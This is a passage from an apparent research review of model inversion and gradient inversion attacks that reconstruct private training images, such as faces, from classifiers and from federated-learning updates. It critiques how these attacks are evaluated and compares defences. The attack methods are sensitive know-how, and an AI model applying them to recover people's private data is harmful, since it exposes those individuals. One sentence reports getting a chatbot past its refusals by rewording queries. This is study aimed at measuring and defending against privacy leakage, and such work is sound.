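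IF-GMI provides better support for the claim. On a ResNet-152 trained on CelebA, switching the public data from FFHQ to MetFaces reduced PPA's accuracy from 81% to 40%, but IF-GMI's only from 91% to 78%. A generator that makes the wrong kind of face evidently still contains usable parts, which an attacker can recombine by searching its intermediate features. However, Qiu and colleagues chose the number of blocks for each pair of datasets using attack accuracy on ten of the private classes. An attacker could not do this, because they would have no evaluation model trained on the private data. Also, the more freely a search can leave the generator's own images, the more the measured accuracy depends on the evaluation model, whose classifications later researchers re-examined.

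In their third example, Struppek and colleagues attacked dog breed classifiers trained on pictures of dogs in all kinds of scenes. They used a generator trained on frontal portraits of dogs and reached 92% to 95%. The two datasets share some breeds, so the public data included some of the classes the attacker wanted to reconstruct, much as if someone attacking a face recognition model already had photographs of some of the victims.

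In all of these tests, the attacker has a generator for the right kind of object. The claim holds when the framing changes, and for the best attack it largely holds when the change is from photographs to art. Yang and colleagues' inverse network trained on CIFAR-10 is the only case here where the public data show entirely different objects, and its reconstructions were poor. That was an early black-box attack, and none of the later results show how well a modern search would work with a generator of unrelated objects, such as aeroplanes and cats.

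## How many reported reconstructions show the right person

Nearly all success rates for attacks on face classifiers are attack accuracies, meaning the share of reconstructions that an evaluation model labels as the victim. An image can get that label without looking like the victim. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) replaced the evaluation model with a judge that compares each reconstruction with real photographs of the victim. Two attacks on a FaceScrub classifier had attack accuracies of 91% and 96%, but the judge accepted only 28% and 34% of their images, respectively.

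### Choosing from a list of names

To measure attack accuracy, researchers train a second classifier $E$ on the private photographs, with the same names as classes. They give it each reconstruction $x_i$, made for the name $y_i$, and count how often that name is its first choice:

$$\text{attack accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max_k\, p_E(k \mid x_i) = y_i\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the first choice is $y_i$ and 0 otherwise. Zhang and colleagues introduced this procedure with their GAN attack. It needs a second network because the attack has already pushed the target model's confidence as high as it can, so high confidence from that model doesn't show that the reconstruction is of the right person.

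The second network usually has a different design, but it is not fully independent of the first because it learned from the same photographs to tell the same people apart. If most of the private photographs of one actor have a reddish background, both networks can learn to associate that colour with his name. Both may then accept a reconstruction of a stranger against a red wall as the actor.

The evaluation model must also assign every face to one of 530 people, so it labels a face as the victim even if the face resembles the victim only slightly more than it resembles any of the other 529. Attack accuracy therefore measures relative resemblance, a much lower standard than showing the right person.

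*An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline* (2025) instead trains the evaluation model on public data and gives it a different architecture from the target model. Excluding the private photographs should remove some of the errors the two models share, such as the red background. But the evaluation model still sorts images into a fixed set of classes, so a vague resemblance can still count as a match.

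### What the other measures miss

Most papers report other measures alongside attack accuracy. Feature distance compares the features that a network computes for a reconstruction with the average features of the victim's photographs. Nearest-neighbour distance uses the closest photograph instead of the average. Wen and colleagues point out that such results depend on which network computes the features. If it is the evaluation model, that model's errors also affect the distance. Researchers can also compare pixels directly, but then the result depends on which photograph they choose. An attack can get a good average distance by producing many near-copies of a single photograph.

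The usual measure of realism is the Fréchet inception distance, or FID. It runs two sets of images through a standard network and summarises each set's features by their mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ (how the features vary together):

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}\big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

Here $\operatorname{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and a lower FID means that the two sets are more alike. The formula doesn't use identity labels, so matching every reconstructed face to the wrong person would leave the FID unchanged. A generator trained on the same collection as the private data could also get a low FID without access to the target model.

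FID does not always track realism either. When Wen and colleagues tested attacks on CelebA, Yang and colleagues' inverse network produced images that were clearly faces but had an FID of about 358. DeepInversion, which uses no generator and matches statistics stored in the target model's normalisation layers, had a better FID of 235, although some of its images had little recognisable content.

Another approach is to train a new classifier on the reconstructions and test it on real photographs. If it does well, the reconstructions contain what a classifier needs, but they may not resemble the private data. Wen and colleagues used a model-copying method to generate images that looked nothing like the private data, and a classifier trained on them was still highly accurate.

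Their own proposal defines a reconstruction attack as one that returns exactly as many images as the private dataset contains and chooses among candidates without consulting the private data. Otherwise, an attacker could "reconstruct" any dataset by returning every possible arrangement of pixels. They then report FID, the average distance to the nearest private photograph, and the share of private photographs matched at least once.

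These measures are suited to estimating how much of a dataset an attack copies. Li et al. use a score that combines distance and diversity for the same purpose, because existing measures capture a person's general appearance rather than the content of one photograph. Ho and colleagues instead tested whether a reconstruction at least shows the right person.

### False positives as adversarial examples

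A false positive, as Ho and colleagues use the term, is a reconstruction that a network assigns to the victim although it does not show the victim. Write $T$ for the target model, $x_y$ for a real photograph of person $y$, $x_y^r$ for the reconstruction and $o$ for an ideal observer. Then a false positive satisfies

$$T(x_y^r) = T(x_y) = y \quad\text{and}\quad o(x_y^r) \neq o(x_y)$$

This is also the definition of a Type I adversarial example, an image so different from the original that an ideal observer would label it differently, although the classifier gives it the same label. The random-looking images labelled as aeroplanes were Type I examples. In the better-known Type II, a change too small to notice alters the classifier's label, as with the school bus that a network labelled as an ostrich. Model inversion attacks adjust an image step by step to raise a fixed classifier's confidence,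 which is one way to produce Type I examples.

The match between the definitions is limited evidence, because any wrong face that the target model accepts satisfies both, whatever the reason for the mistake. Ho and colleagues therefore also tested whether such faces fool other networks trained on similar data for the same task, as adversarial examples often do.

They took the reconstructions that PPA had made from a ResNet-18 trained on FaceScrub and kept only those that did not show the victim. An Inception-v3 evaluation model still classified 89.04% of them as the victim. As a control, they drew the same number of photographs of strangers from FFHQ and assigned each a random FaceScrub name. The evaluation model's prediction matched the assigned name for 0.94% of these. With MaxViT as the evaluation model, the figures were 73.95% and 0.22%. For PLG-MI on CelebA, they were 97.55% and zero.

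The contrast is large, but the control is too easy because a random stranger has no reason to resemble the person whose name was randomly assigned. The attack searches for a face that the target model associates with the victim, so even a near miss may have the right sex, age, hair and jaw. An evaluation model that has to choose among 530 names would then pick the victim because of this resemblance, without any adversarial pattern in the image. A fairer control would use photographs of strangers whom the target model confidently mistakes for the victim. Ho and colleagues did not run this control, so their experiment shows that the two networks make the same mistakes, but not how many of these mistakes are adversarial.

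Under either explanation, the rejected images contain information from the target model. Compared with the prior-only baseline of about 0.2%, 89% is a large leak. Another network can use the leaked information to match an image to a name, but that information may be of little use to an attacker who wants to know what the victim looks like.

### Scoring the images again

The new judge is Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model that accepts images as well as text. It receives a reconstruction alongside four real photographs of the victim and answers only yes or no to whether they show the same person. Its instructions are to allow for differences in age, lighting, hairstyle and glasses. Scoring about 72,000 images cost roughly $21.

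Ho and colleagues applied it to 27 setups, each a combination of an attack, a target model and a pair of public and private datasets. Four of the target models had defences against inversion. The judge accepted at most 80% of the images in each setup.

The results for PPA on the ResNet-18 show how little the two measures have in common. Out of 1,000 reconstructions, the new judge accepts 28.37%, or about 284, and rejects the other 716. The evaluation model accepts 94.58% of the 284 (about 269 images) and 90.09% of the 716 (about 645), which together give its attack accuracy of 91.39%. The new judge accepts 29% of the images that the evaluation model accepts, compared with 28% of all the images.

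The evaluation model and the new judge can accept similar shares of the reconstructions while disagreeing about which ones to accept. For KED-MI on a VGG16 network trained on CelebA, the evaluation model accepts 73% of the reconstructions and the judge accepts 70%. But the evaluation model accepts 75% of the images that the judge accepts and 70% of those the judge rejects.

The measures agreed best on dog breeds, where the evaluation model accepted 89% of the images that the judge accepted and 61% of those the judge rejected. The problem also occurs without white-box access. In an additional test of an attack that sees only the predicted label, the evaluation model accepted 82% of the images that the judge accepted and 79% of those the judge rejected.

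### Changing only the prior

The re-scoring includes several pairs of setups that differ only in the generator's training data. The first three attacks in the table target a VGG16 trained on CelebA, and IF-GMI targets a ResNet-18 trained on FaceScrub. The table gives the percentage of reconstructions that each measure accepts.

| Attack | Public data | New judge | Evaluation model |
|---|---|---|---|
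| PLG-MI | CelebA | 73.73 | 98.73 |
| | FFHQ | 48.47 | 88.67 |
| LOMMA | CelebA | 79.93 | 90.13 |
| | FFHQ | 55.27 | 63.07 |
| KED-MI | CelebA | 69.53 | 73.13 |
| | FFHQ | 38.07 | 42.47 |
| IF-GMI | FFHQ | 34.46 | 95.85 |
| | MetFaces | 1.56 | 72.50 |

Some of these acceptances are mistakes. When Ho and colleagues tested the judge on photographs of two different people, it wrongly accepted 4.41% of the pairs from FaceScrub and 8.25% of those from CelebA. These rates approximate the prior-only baseline, because a generator used without the target model also produces an unrelated person's face. PLG-MI's gain over that baseline is about 65 percentage points with CelebA as public data and 40 with FFHQ. The target model is the same in both cases, so the drop of more than a third comes from the change in public data.

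PLG-MI's score fell by only 10 points under the evaluation model, compared with 25 on the new measure. But for LOMMA and KED-MI the two measures fell by similar amounts, so attack accuracy does not always hide the effect of a weaker prior.

The old measure hid the effect almost completely for IF-GMI. With a generator trained on the MetFaces artworks, the attack still scores 72.50% by that measure, but the new judge accepts only 1.56% of its reconstructions. The judge accepts more pairs of different people (4.41%), so this result is no evidence that the attack revealed anyone's face. It also weakens the best support for the claim that strong attacks still work when the generator is trained on art instead of photographs. Qiu and colleagues' own distance measurements had already suggested the same problem.

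The judge may have been too strict with these images. Its instructions mention ageing and glasses but not painting, and Ho and colleagues did not check how often it recognises a real person in a painted portrait. The 72.50% is also far above chance, so the images contain some information that the target model learned about the victims.

### Defences that mislead the evaluation model

The old measure, attack accuracy, also distorts comparisons between defences. PPA's attack accuracy on an undefended ResNet-101 was 85%, while the new judge accepted 29% of the images. TL-DMI, a defence that takes a network trained on public data and trains only its later layers on the private data, cut attack accuracy by about 50 points, to 34%, but cut the judge's acceptance rate by less than four points, to 25%. RoLSS, which removes some of the connections that let signals skip layers, looked worse than TL-DMI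 by attack accuracy, at 43%, but better by the judge's acceptance rate, at 19%.

Ho and colleagues suggest that TL-DMI mainly stops false positives from carrying over to the evaluation model. All of the evaluation model's layers were trained on the private data, while the defended network's early layers still respond to public features, so the two no longer make the same mistakes. This explanation fits the figures, but Ho and colleagues did not test it separately. Negative label smoothing (NegLS) did best on both measures, with 17% and 11%. Smith and colleagues report that their adapted attack had much higher success against NegLS, but they measured this with an evaluation model, so nobody knows how many of those images show the right face.

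### The new judge's own errors

Ho and colleagues chose Gemini because it did well on real photographs. It recognised about 94% of same-person pairs from FaceScrub and never refused to answer. Reconstructions are harder to judge, because a failed one may still share many features with the victim, while two randomly chosen people often look quite different.

To test the judge, Gemini, on reconstructions, they showed four people 300 images from ten setups and kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. Gemini accepted 95.16% of the images that people accepted and 22.88% of those they rejected, which correspond to 59 of 62 and 35 of 153 images. It therefore accepted 94 images, while people accepted 62, and more than a third of its acceptances were wrong. The other 85 images, on which the raters split, would presumably have been even harder to judge.

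Many of the new figures are thus probably still too high. If $s$ is the true share of reconstructions that show the right person, the judge should accept about

$$0.95\,s + 0.23\,(1 - s)$$

Setting this equal to PPA's 28.37% gives $s \approx 8\%$. Using the 4.41% error rate for unrelated photographs instead gives about 27%. Neither estimate is reliable, because nobody has measured the judge's error rate for each attack, and it cannot be 23% everywhere, since the judge accepted only 1.56% of the images made with MetFaces. PLG-MI's 73.73% is much less sensitive to the error rate, and the same correction lowers it only to about 70%.

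The judge's errors also make the old measure look worse than it is. They put some wrong faces among the accepted images and some right ones among the rejected, which pulls the evaluation model's two acceptance rates closer together. In a further comparison, the evaluation model accepted 43.70% of the images that people rejected, and the new judge accepted 15.13%. The new judge is clearly better, but 43.70% is well below the evaluation model's 70% to 99% in most undefended setups when Gemini's verdicts determined which images were wrong. Ho and colleagues do not say why 15.13% differs from the earlier 22.88%, or which attacks these images came from. If most came from weaker attacks such as KED-MI, that could explain part of the evaluation model's lower rate.

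Relying on one company's model is another weakness. Gemini 2.5 gave almost the same result as Gemini 2.0 for PPA (29.08% against 28.37%), but two versions from the same developer may share their errors. Changing the four reference photographs barely changed the result. Rewording the question changed it by about three percentage points, more than some of the differences between target models. For example, the judge accepted 30.19% of PPA's images from a MaxViT classifier and 28.37% from the ResNet-18, and that gap is too small to show which network leaks more.

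Ho and colleagues could have checked the reconstructions with another company's model, ChatGPT-5. It at first refused more than three-quarters of their queries, but after they removed the wording about identity, it accepted 95.19% of same-person pairs and 5.57% of different-person pairs. They do not report using it to score the reconstructions again.

### Single photographs and a planted mark

Wen and colleagues also used a language model as a judge, but asked it to compare reconstructions from different networks. They trained six networks on between 1,000 and 20,000 CelebA photographs, with the same 1,000 target photographs in every training set. For each target, they showed GPT-4o one reconstruction from each network and asked which was the most similar. With PLG-MI, GPT-4o chose the image from the smallest training set 28% of the time and the one from the largest 8% of the time, where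 random choice would give 17%. FID, in contrast, improved from 128 to 85 as the training set grew.

Models trained on smaller sets also memorised more. Wen and colleagues measure memorisation as the drop in a model's chance of labelling a photograph correctly when that photograph is left out of training. This drop averaged 1.00 for the smallest set and 0.30 for the largest, so reconstructions of single photographs seem better when the model memorises more. But GPT-4o had to pick one of the six images even if none looked like the target, so its choices don't measure how good the best one was.

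They also tested whether the attacks merely fill in plausible content from the public data. The GAN attacks performed only moderately worse when FFHQ replaced CelebA as the public data, and after similar swaps for digits and objects, so they conclude that the attacks do more than fill in such content. This is weak support, because they measured the drops by FID, which doesn't depend on who is in the picture. The larger losses in Ho and colleagues' comparison are better evidence of how much the prior matters for getting the person right.

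Another of their experiments needs no judge. They trained a network on CelebA photographs, some of which had a black square of 16 by 16 pixels in the bottom right corner. The square appeared clearly in the reconstructions from DeepInversion and GMI. DeepInversion uses no public data, so its square can only have come from the target model. The same is true of GMI only if its generator was trained on photographs without the square. Yang and colleagues' inverse network never reproduced the square, even when some of the attacker's own photographs contained it. But an identical mark repeated across many photographs is much easier to learn than one person's features, so recovering the square does not show that an attack can recover a face without a prior.

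## Reconstructing inputs from gradients, with and without a prior

The server in federated learning has far more information than an attacker who inverts a face classifier starting from little more than a name, because each participant's gradient contains one number for every weight in the network. In the simplest case, the server can calculate the input exactly by division, without knowing what such inputs usually look like.

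### Recovering an input by division

In a fully connected layer, each neuron multiplies every input value by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant called the bias. Most networks then apply a function called ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. Write $W$ for one neuron's weights, $b$ for its bias and $\delta$ for its error signal, which is how fast the loss rises as the neuron's sum rises. Raising a weight slightly changes the sum in proportion to the input value it multiplies, while raising the bias changes the sum one for one. For an input $x$, the gradients are therefore

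$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \delta\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \delta$$

and dividing the first by the second returns $x$. Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No More Guessing*, build on this fact, which researchers have used since at least 2017.

If a neuron's input is $(0.2, 0.8)$ and its error signal is 0.5, its weight gradient is $(0.1, 0.4)$ and its bias gradient is 0.5. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives back $(0.2, 0.8)$. This works unless the error signal is zero, as it is when the input to the neuron's ReLU is negative. The division would recover random static as accurately as a face, so a prior could not improve the result.

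Now suppose the participant adds a second input, $(0.6, 0.4)$, with the same error signal. Its weight gradient is $(0.3, 0.2)$ and its bias gradient is 0.5. The server sees only the totals, $(0.4, 0.6)$ and 1, and the division returns $(0.4, 0.6)$. This is the average of the two inputs and matches neither. For a batch of $B$ inputs, the division returns the mixture

$$o = \sum_{j=1}^{B} \alpha_j x_j, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{\delta_j}{\sum_k \delta_k}$$

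The shares $\alpha_j$ add up to one, but some can be negative. If the second input had an error signal of −0.25, the result would be $(-0.2, 1.2)$, and an attacker who knows that pixels lie between 0 and 1 would notice the problem. The average $(0.4, 0.6)$ lies within that range, so the attacker would not notice the problem this way.

Image classifiers usually have their fully connected layers at the end, after other layers have condensed the image into a list of features. The division then returns those features, and the attacker still has to find an image that produces them.

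### When the gradient stops being enough

The mixture $(0.4, 0.6)$ could equally have come from $(0.3, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, 0.7)$. A prior may let the attacker rule out one of the pairs. Other neurons provide other mixtures, so a small batch need not be ambiguous, but ambiguity tends to grow with batch size.

Noise and compression also remove information. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) describes defences as functions that change the gradient $g$ before the participant sends it. One adds random noise. Another, called pruning, keeps only the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. If noise changes the gradients for the single input from $(0.1, 0.4)$ and 0.5 to $(0.2, 0.4)$ and 0.4, the division returns $(0.5, 1)$, which is a valid input but the wrong one. If pruning keeps the two largest of the three numbers, the division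 returns $(0, 0.8)$, which is also valid but wrong.

Ren and Zhang also derive a lower bound on the error. Suppose that moving the input by some distance changes the gradient by at most $\ell$ times that distance. Then any input that reproduces the altered gradient $g'$ exactly must lie at least

$$\frac{\lVert g' - g\rVert}{\ell}$$

from the true one. An attacker who fits a noisy gradient perfectly is therefore sure to get the wrong input. The bound does not cover an attacker who accepts a poorer fit in exchange for a more probable image, which is the choice that a prior makes possible.

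Participants often take several training steps before sending the server only the total change in their weights. A participant with 16 images, using batches of four and two passes through the data, takes eight steps. The server has the weights from the start of the first step, but it has to simulate the weights for each later step.

### Gradient matching with stronger and stronger priors

When division fails, attackers search. They start with a guess, compute the gradient it would have produced, and adjust the guess to bring that gradient closer to the real one. Most of these attacks solve a version of

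$$\hat x = \arg\min_x \; d\big(\nabla_\theta L(x, y),\, g\big) + \lambda R(x)$$

where $d$ measures the mismatch between the gradients, $y$ is the label, $R$ penalises images that are improbable under the prior, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty. Zhu, Liu and Han's *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019) had no term $R$ and used the squared distance for $d$. Its public code attacked a small, shallow network with smooth activations, as Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, point out.

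Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *Inverting Gradients*, added the smoothness prior and changed the mismatch:

$$1 - \frac{\langle \nabla_\theta L(x,y),\, g\rangle}{\lVert \nabla_\theta L(x,y)\rVert\,\lVert g\rVert} + \lambda\,\text{TV}(x)$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so only their directions matter. TV is the total variation penalty. With these changes, the attack worked on deeper networks and larger images.

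GradInversion (2021) added information from batch normalisation. A layer of this kind subtracts the batch's mean $\mu_l$ from its activations and divides by the standard deviation, and it also keeps running averages of both statistics. The attacker penalises candidates whose statistics differ from reference values:

$$R(x) = \sum_l \Big(\lVert \mu_l(x) - \mu_l^{\text{ref}}\rVert + \lVert \sigma_l^2(x) - (\sigma_l^{\text{ref}})^2\rVert\Big)$$

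Participants often send their running averages to the server with the gradient. Valadi and colleagues show that these disclose more than earlier attacks used. Under the usual setting, a new running average is nine-tenths the old one and one-tenth the batch's own value, so

$$\mu^{\text{batch}} = 10\,\mu^{\text{new}} - 9\,\mu^{\text{old}}$$

If the server sent out a mean of 2 and gets back 2.3, the private batch had a mean of 5.

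Later attacks used generators. GIAS (Jeon and colleagues, 2021) replaces the image $x$ with a generator's output $G(z)$ and searches for the latent code $z$, then adjusts the generator's weights to fit the gradient better. GGL (2022) searches only for the latent code and often misses fine detail. GIFD (2023) adjusts the values passed between the generator's blocks, and IF-GMI applied the same idea to classifiers a year later.

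Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models*, ran these attacks on the same convolutional network with CelebA faces, alongside their own attack, GGSS-R. They report the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which for pixels between 0 and 1 is

$$\text{PSNR} = -10\log_{10}(\text{mean squared error})$$

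in decibels (dB). A typical error of 0.1 per pixel gives 20 dB, and an error of 0.01 gives 40 dB. For comparison, a uniform grey square gets about 10.8 dB against an image whose pixel values are spread evenly from 0 to 1. It does somewhat better against most photographs, because their values are less spread out.

| Attack | Prior | One image | One image, noise variance 0.01 | Batch of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
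| Deep Leakage from Gradients | valid pixel range | 13.2 | 6.6 | 8.4 |
| Inverting Gradients | smoothness | 17.1 | 11.3 | 9.5 |
| GradInversion | normalisation statistics | 16.5 | 10.5 | 9.2 |
| GIAS | GAN | 13.4 | 12.1 | 8.9 |
| GGL | GAN, codes only | 17.5 | 13.9 | not run |
| GIFD | GAN, inner features | 20.1 | 13.7 | 10.3 |
| GGSS-R | diffusion model | 41.1 | 15.0 | 12.1 |

A more informative prior did not always help. With a clean gradient, GIAS did about as well as the attack with no image prior, and worse than Inverting Gradients, which assumed only smoothness. Noise lowered GIAS's score by 1.3 dB and Inverting Gradients' by 5.8 dB, leaving GIAS ahead. The generator matters more as the gradient becomes less informative. But the scores with noise are so close to the grey square's that much of the reconstruction may be a plausible face that the generator would have produced anyway. The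 comparison has no prior-only baseline, in which the generator is used without the gradient. Meng and colleagues also ran their competitors' methods themselves, so some of the older attacks might do better with more tuning.

### Diffusion models as priors

GGSS-R uses a diffusion model trained on FFHQ faces and starts from pure noise. At each step, the diffusion model estimates the clean image $\hat x_0$, and the attacker computes the gradient that this estimate would produce. The attacker then moves the noisy image $x_t$ in the direction that most reduces the mismatch:

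$$x_{t-1} = \mu_t - \sqrt{n}\,\sigma_t\,\frac{\nabla_{x_t}\lVert g(\hat x_0) - g\rVert}{\big\lVert\nabla_{x_t}\lVert g(\hat x_0) - g\rVert\big\rVert}$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the next image the diffusion model predicts, $n$ is the number of pixel values and $\sigma_t$ is the standard deviation of the random noise the model would normally add to each value. That noise has a typical length of $\sqrt n\,\sigma_t$, so the guided step is as long as the random step it replaces. In practice, Meng and colleagues mix the two, giving the guided direction a weight of 20%.

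A diffusion model trained on faces is still a prior, although Meng and colleagues call their attack "prior-free" because the model need not match the private data. Reconstructions were worse when the private images were not faces. Against the convolutional network, the attack reached 41 dB on faces and 26 dB on LSUN, a collection of photographs of scenes and objects. Against a fully connected network with three layers, the gap was only 5 dB (43 and 38), probably because the gradient of such a network determines more of the image, so the reconstruction depends less on the prior. Meng and colleagues also report results for ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images, but the LSUN comparison is safer evidence because the ImageNet figures are inconsistent for four of the six networks. The reported PSNR values for those four are 25 to 28 dB, while the mean squared errors beside them correspond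 to 35 to 40 dB.

Against ResNet-18, the attack reached 10.8 dB on faces, no better than a grey square. The diffusion model and the private images were the same as in the other tests, so the difference came from the network. Meng and colleagues relate this to how strongly each network's gradient changes when the input changes. Their measure of this is 0.17 for ResNet-18 and between 8.7 and 52.7 for the other five networks. Higher values correspond only roughly to better reconstructions, although they conclude that the relationship is consistent. On faces, the network with a value of 8.7 gave 45 dB, while one with 18.5 gave 41 dB.

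GGSS-R reached 28 dB on faces with a noise variance of 0.0001, 15 dB at 0.01 and 9 dB at 0.1. As Ren and Zhang's bound would suggest, reconstructions improved early in the search, then got worse as it began to fit the noise. The reported scores come from the best point in the search, which an attacker cannot identify without the original photograph. At a variance of 0.01, GGSS-R led GGL by only 1.1 dB, so a real attacker might see no advantage. Other attackers have used diffusion models to denoise differentially private gradients themselves (see the discussion of privacy guarantees).

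*GUIDE* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) instead applies the diffusion model after the attack. The attacker computes the update a participant would have sent for some public images and runs an existing attack on it. This produces pairs of damaged reconstructions and originals, about 106,000 in each of the two main tests. The attacker trains a denoising model on these pairs and applies it to reconstructions of the private images. The model therefore learns the typical errors of one attack, as well as what images generally look like.

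One test added GUIDE to the Cocktail Party Attack, which separates the mixed features in a fully connected layer and then looks for images that match them. On batches of 256 ImageNet pictures, GUIDE raised PSNR from 12.4 to 14.8 dB. DreamSim, a measure of perceived difference on which lower is better, fell from 0.60 to 0.44. LPIPS, an older perceptual measure, got worse, rising from 0.48 to 0.54. Carletti and colleagues trust DreamSim more because it agrees better with their own visual comparison.

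The other test used a face recognition network and participants who made five passes through their data before reporting. DreamSim fell from 0.56 to 0.30 when the public and private faces came from the same collection but showed different people. It fell only from 0.54 to 0.37 when the private faces came from FFHQ instead, so the mismatch removed about a third of the gain.

Compression offered less protection than it seemed to. Carletti and colleagues pruned the gradients with a sparsity setting of 0.95 and trained the denoiser on reconstructions from pruned gradients. Denoising then lowered DreamSim to 0.30, the same as without pruning. When participants rounded their gradients to three bits, denoising lowered it from 0.75 to 0.53. On ImageNet pictures, adding noise to the gradients was a more effective defense. With a standard deviation of 0.001 or more, the base attack recovered so little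 that denoising improved DreamSim only from 0.87 to 0.84.

DreamSim compares features such as pose and shape, so a denoiser that turns a blur into any plausible face with the right pose could lower the score. Carletti and colleagues suggest that some of the faces may be recognisable, but their measures don't test identity.

### Vision transformers and missing positions

Many developers now adapt large pretrained networks with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The server then sees gradients only for the parts being trained. In *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026) attacked a vision transformer adapted this way, where the gradient has about 3.5 million numbers instead of about 21 million.

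A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and adds to each a list of numbers, called a positional embedding, that marks its place. If these embeddings are frozen, the gradient contains little information about where each patch belongs. In this case, GIAS produced reconstructions with jumbled patches, even though its generator normally produces coherent images. Badiya and colleagues therefore have the server specify a modified network with trainable positional embeddings in every layer, because the gradients of these embeddings reveal the positions.

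On single images from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, the modification raised GIAS from 15.8 to 25.9 dB. It raised GradViT, which has no generator, only from 15.0 to 16.6 dB. Either the generator or the extra gradients alone gave about 16 dB, while the two together gave about 26 dB. In the attack on face classifiers in *The Secret Revealer*, the model and the prior were likewise each nearly useless alone.

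Mild mismatches did little harm. A generator trained on CIFAR-10 reached 24.2 dB on images from CIFAR-100, which has different classes in the same format. When the generator was trained on one collection of car photographs and the private images came from another, the modification raised PSNR from 9.0 to 20.8 dB. In both tests, the generator still produced the right kind of picture. The 19.5 dB result for CelebA faces is harder to interpret because the generator was trained on CelebA-HQ, a processed selection from CelebA, and may have learned from photographs of the same people.

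The attack reached 21.0 dB on batches of four, 13.7 on batches of 16 and 11.8 on batches of 32. When participants with 16 images took between two and eight steps before reporting, it reached 13.1 to 13.6 dB. GradViT got about 14 dB in those conditions without a generator or the modified network, though GIAS with the modified network did better on LPIPS. When the server saw only the sum of four participants' gradients, with one image each, the reconstructions had a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.59, where 1 means identical images. With four images each, this fell to 0.25.

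Badiya and colleagues describe their server as honest but curious, meaning it follows the agreed procedure and only analyses what it receives. They argue that the extra embeddings leave the network's accuracy unchanged or slightly better, so participants have reason to accept them. Valadi and colleagues use the same term for a server that does not modify the model at all. Diana and colleagues study an openly malicious server but don't allow it to change the network's design. Badiya and colleagues' attack is evidence about servers that can choose a revealing design, and weaker evidence about servers that have to use a standard one.

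### Attacks under more realistic conditions

Huang and colleagues (2021) showed in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* that leading attacks assumed knowledge of the private batch's labels and normalisation statistics, and became much weaker without it. Both assumptions have since become easier to defend in some settings. An attacker can usually work out the labels from the gradient if no two images in the batch share a class. The attacker can also calculate the normalisation statistics exactly from their running averages, provided that participants share those averages and take only one step.

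Valadi and colleagues gave their attacker both advantages, but the attack still mostly failed. They used gradient matching with smoothness and normalisation terms but no generator. They attacked five modern networks using one ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels at a time. Only Swin-T, a type of vision transformer, leaked partly recognisable structure. Reconstructions from ConvNeXt-T and SwinV2-T, the successor to Swin-T, showed traces of colour, while those from ViT-B/16 and MaxViT-T were almost pure noise. The attack on Swin-T failed when a second image was added to the batch. Attacks on three object detectors also failed under normal training conditions.

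Small design choices greatly affected how much could be reconstructed. ResNet-18 has two versions, which normalise either before or after each convolution. With batches of 16 small images, Valadi and colleagues recovered recognisable structure from one version and nothing meaningful from the other. They had to judge this partly by eye because SSIM hardly separated the two, with one set of recognisable reconstructions scoring 0.040 and a set of meaningless ones scoring 0.041. The resistant version became vulnerable when participants normalised with fixed averages, which networks usually do only after training, instead of the batch's own statistics.

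To find out why attacks fail, they tested points on a straight path from random noise to the true image. At each point, they compared a small step towards the true image with ten random steps of the same length. If a random step often reduces the gradient mismatch more, the mismatch can't guide a search from noise to the true image. A random step did better at about 90% of the points or more for the detectors in training, and at 76% for a version of MaxViT-T adapted to small images. For the adapted ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T, the figures were 9% and 1%. The mismatch could guide a search towards the true image in these two models, but the attack still failed, probably because many other images fit the gradient about as well.

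Valadi and colleagues also measured how much an informed starting point helps by starting the attack from the true image mixed with a known amount of noise. On small images, the two Swin networks gave accurate reconstructions from any start, so a better start added almost nothing. For the other three networks, the result was only about as good as the start. They conclude that the information in the gradient limits how much a prior can contribute, and they treat this test as an upper bound on that contribution.

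The bound is less secure than they suggest, because a constraint can help a search more than a good starting point does. In the two-number example, the evidence was $x_1 + 2x_2 = 11$ and the true record was $(3, 4)$. A search that starts nearby at $(2, 3)$ and takes the shortest route to a perfect fit ends at $(2.6, 4.2)$. This is closer to the record, but the search stops there because it already fits the evidence. With the rule that the second number is one more than the first, the search reaches $(3, 4)$ from any start. A generator also constrains the whole search, so it could help most on networks such as ViT-B/16, where the gradient points the right way but leaves several candidates. GradViT's results support this. Its attack on vision transformers reconstructed images of 224 by 224 pixels, using statistics stored in a separately pretrained network as a prior.

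Valadi and colleagues say their conclusion does not cover learned priors. They tested only one target image in each setting and chose the ImageNet image because it was vulnerable on Swin-T, which may have made that network look worse than the others. They warn that the small networks and low resolutions common in medical imaging resemble the setups that leaked.

Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The country's privacy authority concluded that the shared weights might expose patients through gradient inversion, and the project did not continue. But the pilot used tables of patient records, and results for photographs are a poor guide to results for tabular data.

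### Separating a batch without a learned prior

Other attacks return to the exact calculation and try to undo the mixing. Write the batch as a table $X$ with one input per row, and the error signals as a table $\Delta$ with one row per neuron and one column per input. The weight gradient of a fully connected layer is their product,

$$G = \Delta X$$

up to a constant factor for averaging. The server knows only $G$. For any invertible table $Q$, the pair $\Delta Q^{-1}$ and $QX$ has the same product, so infinitely many batches seem possible.

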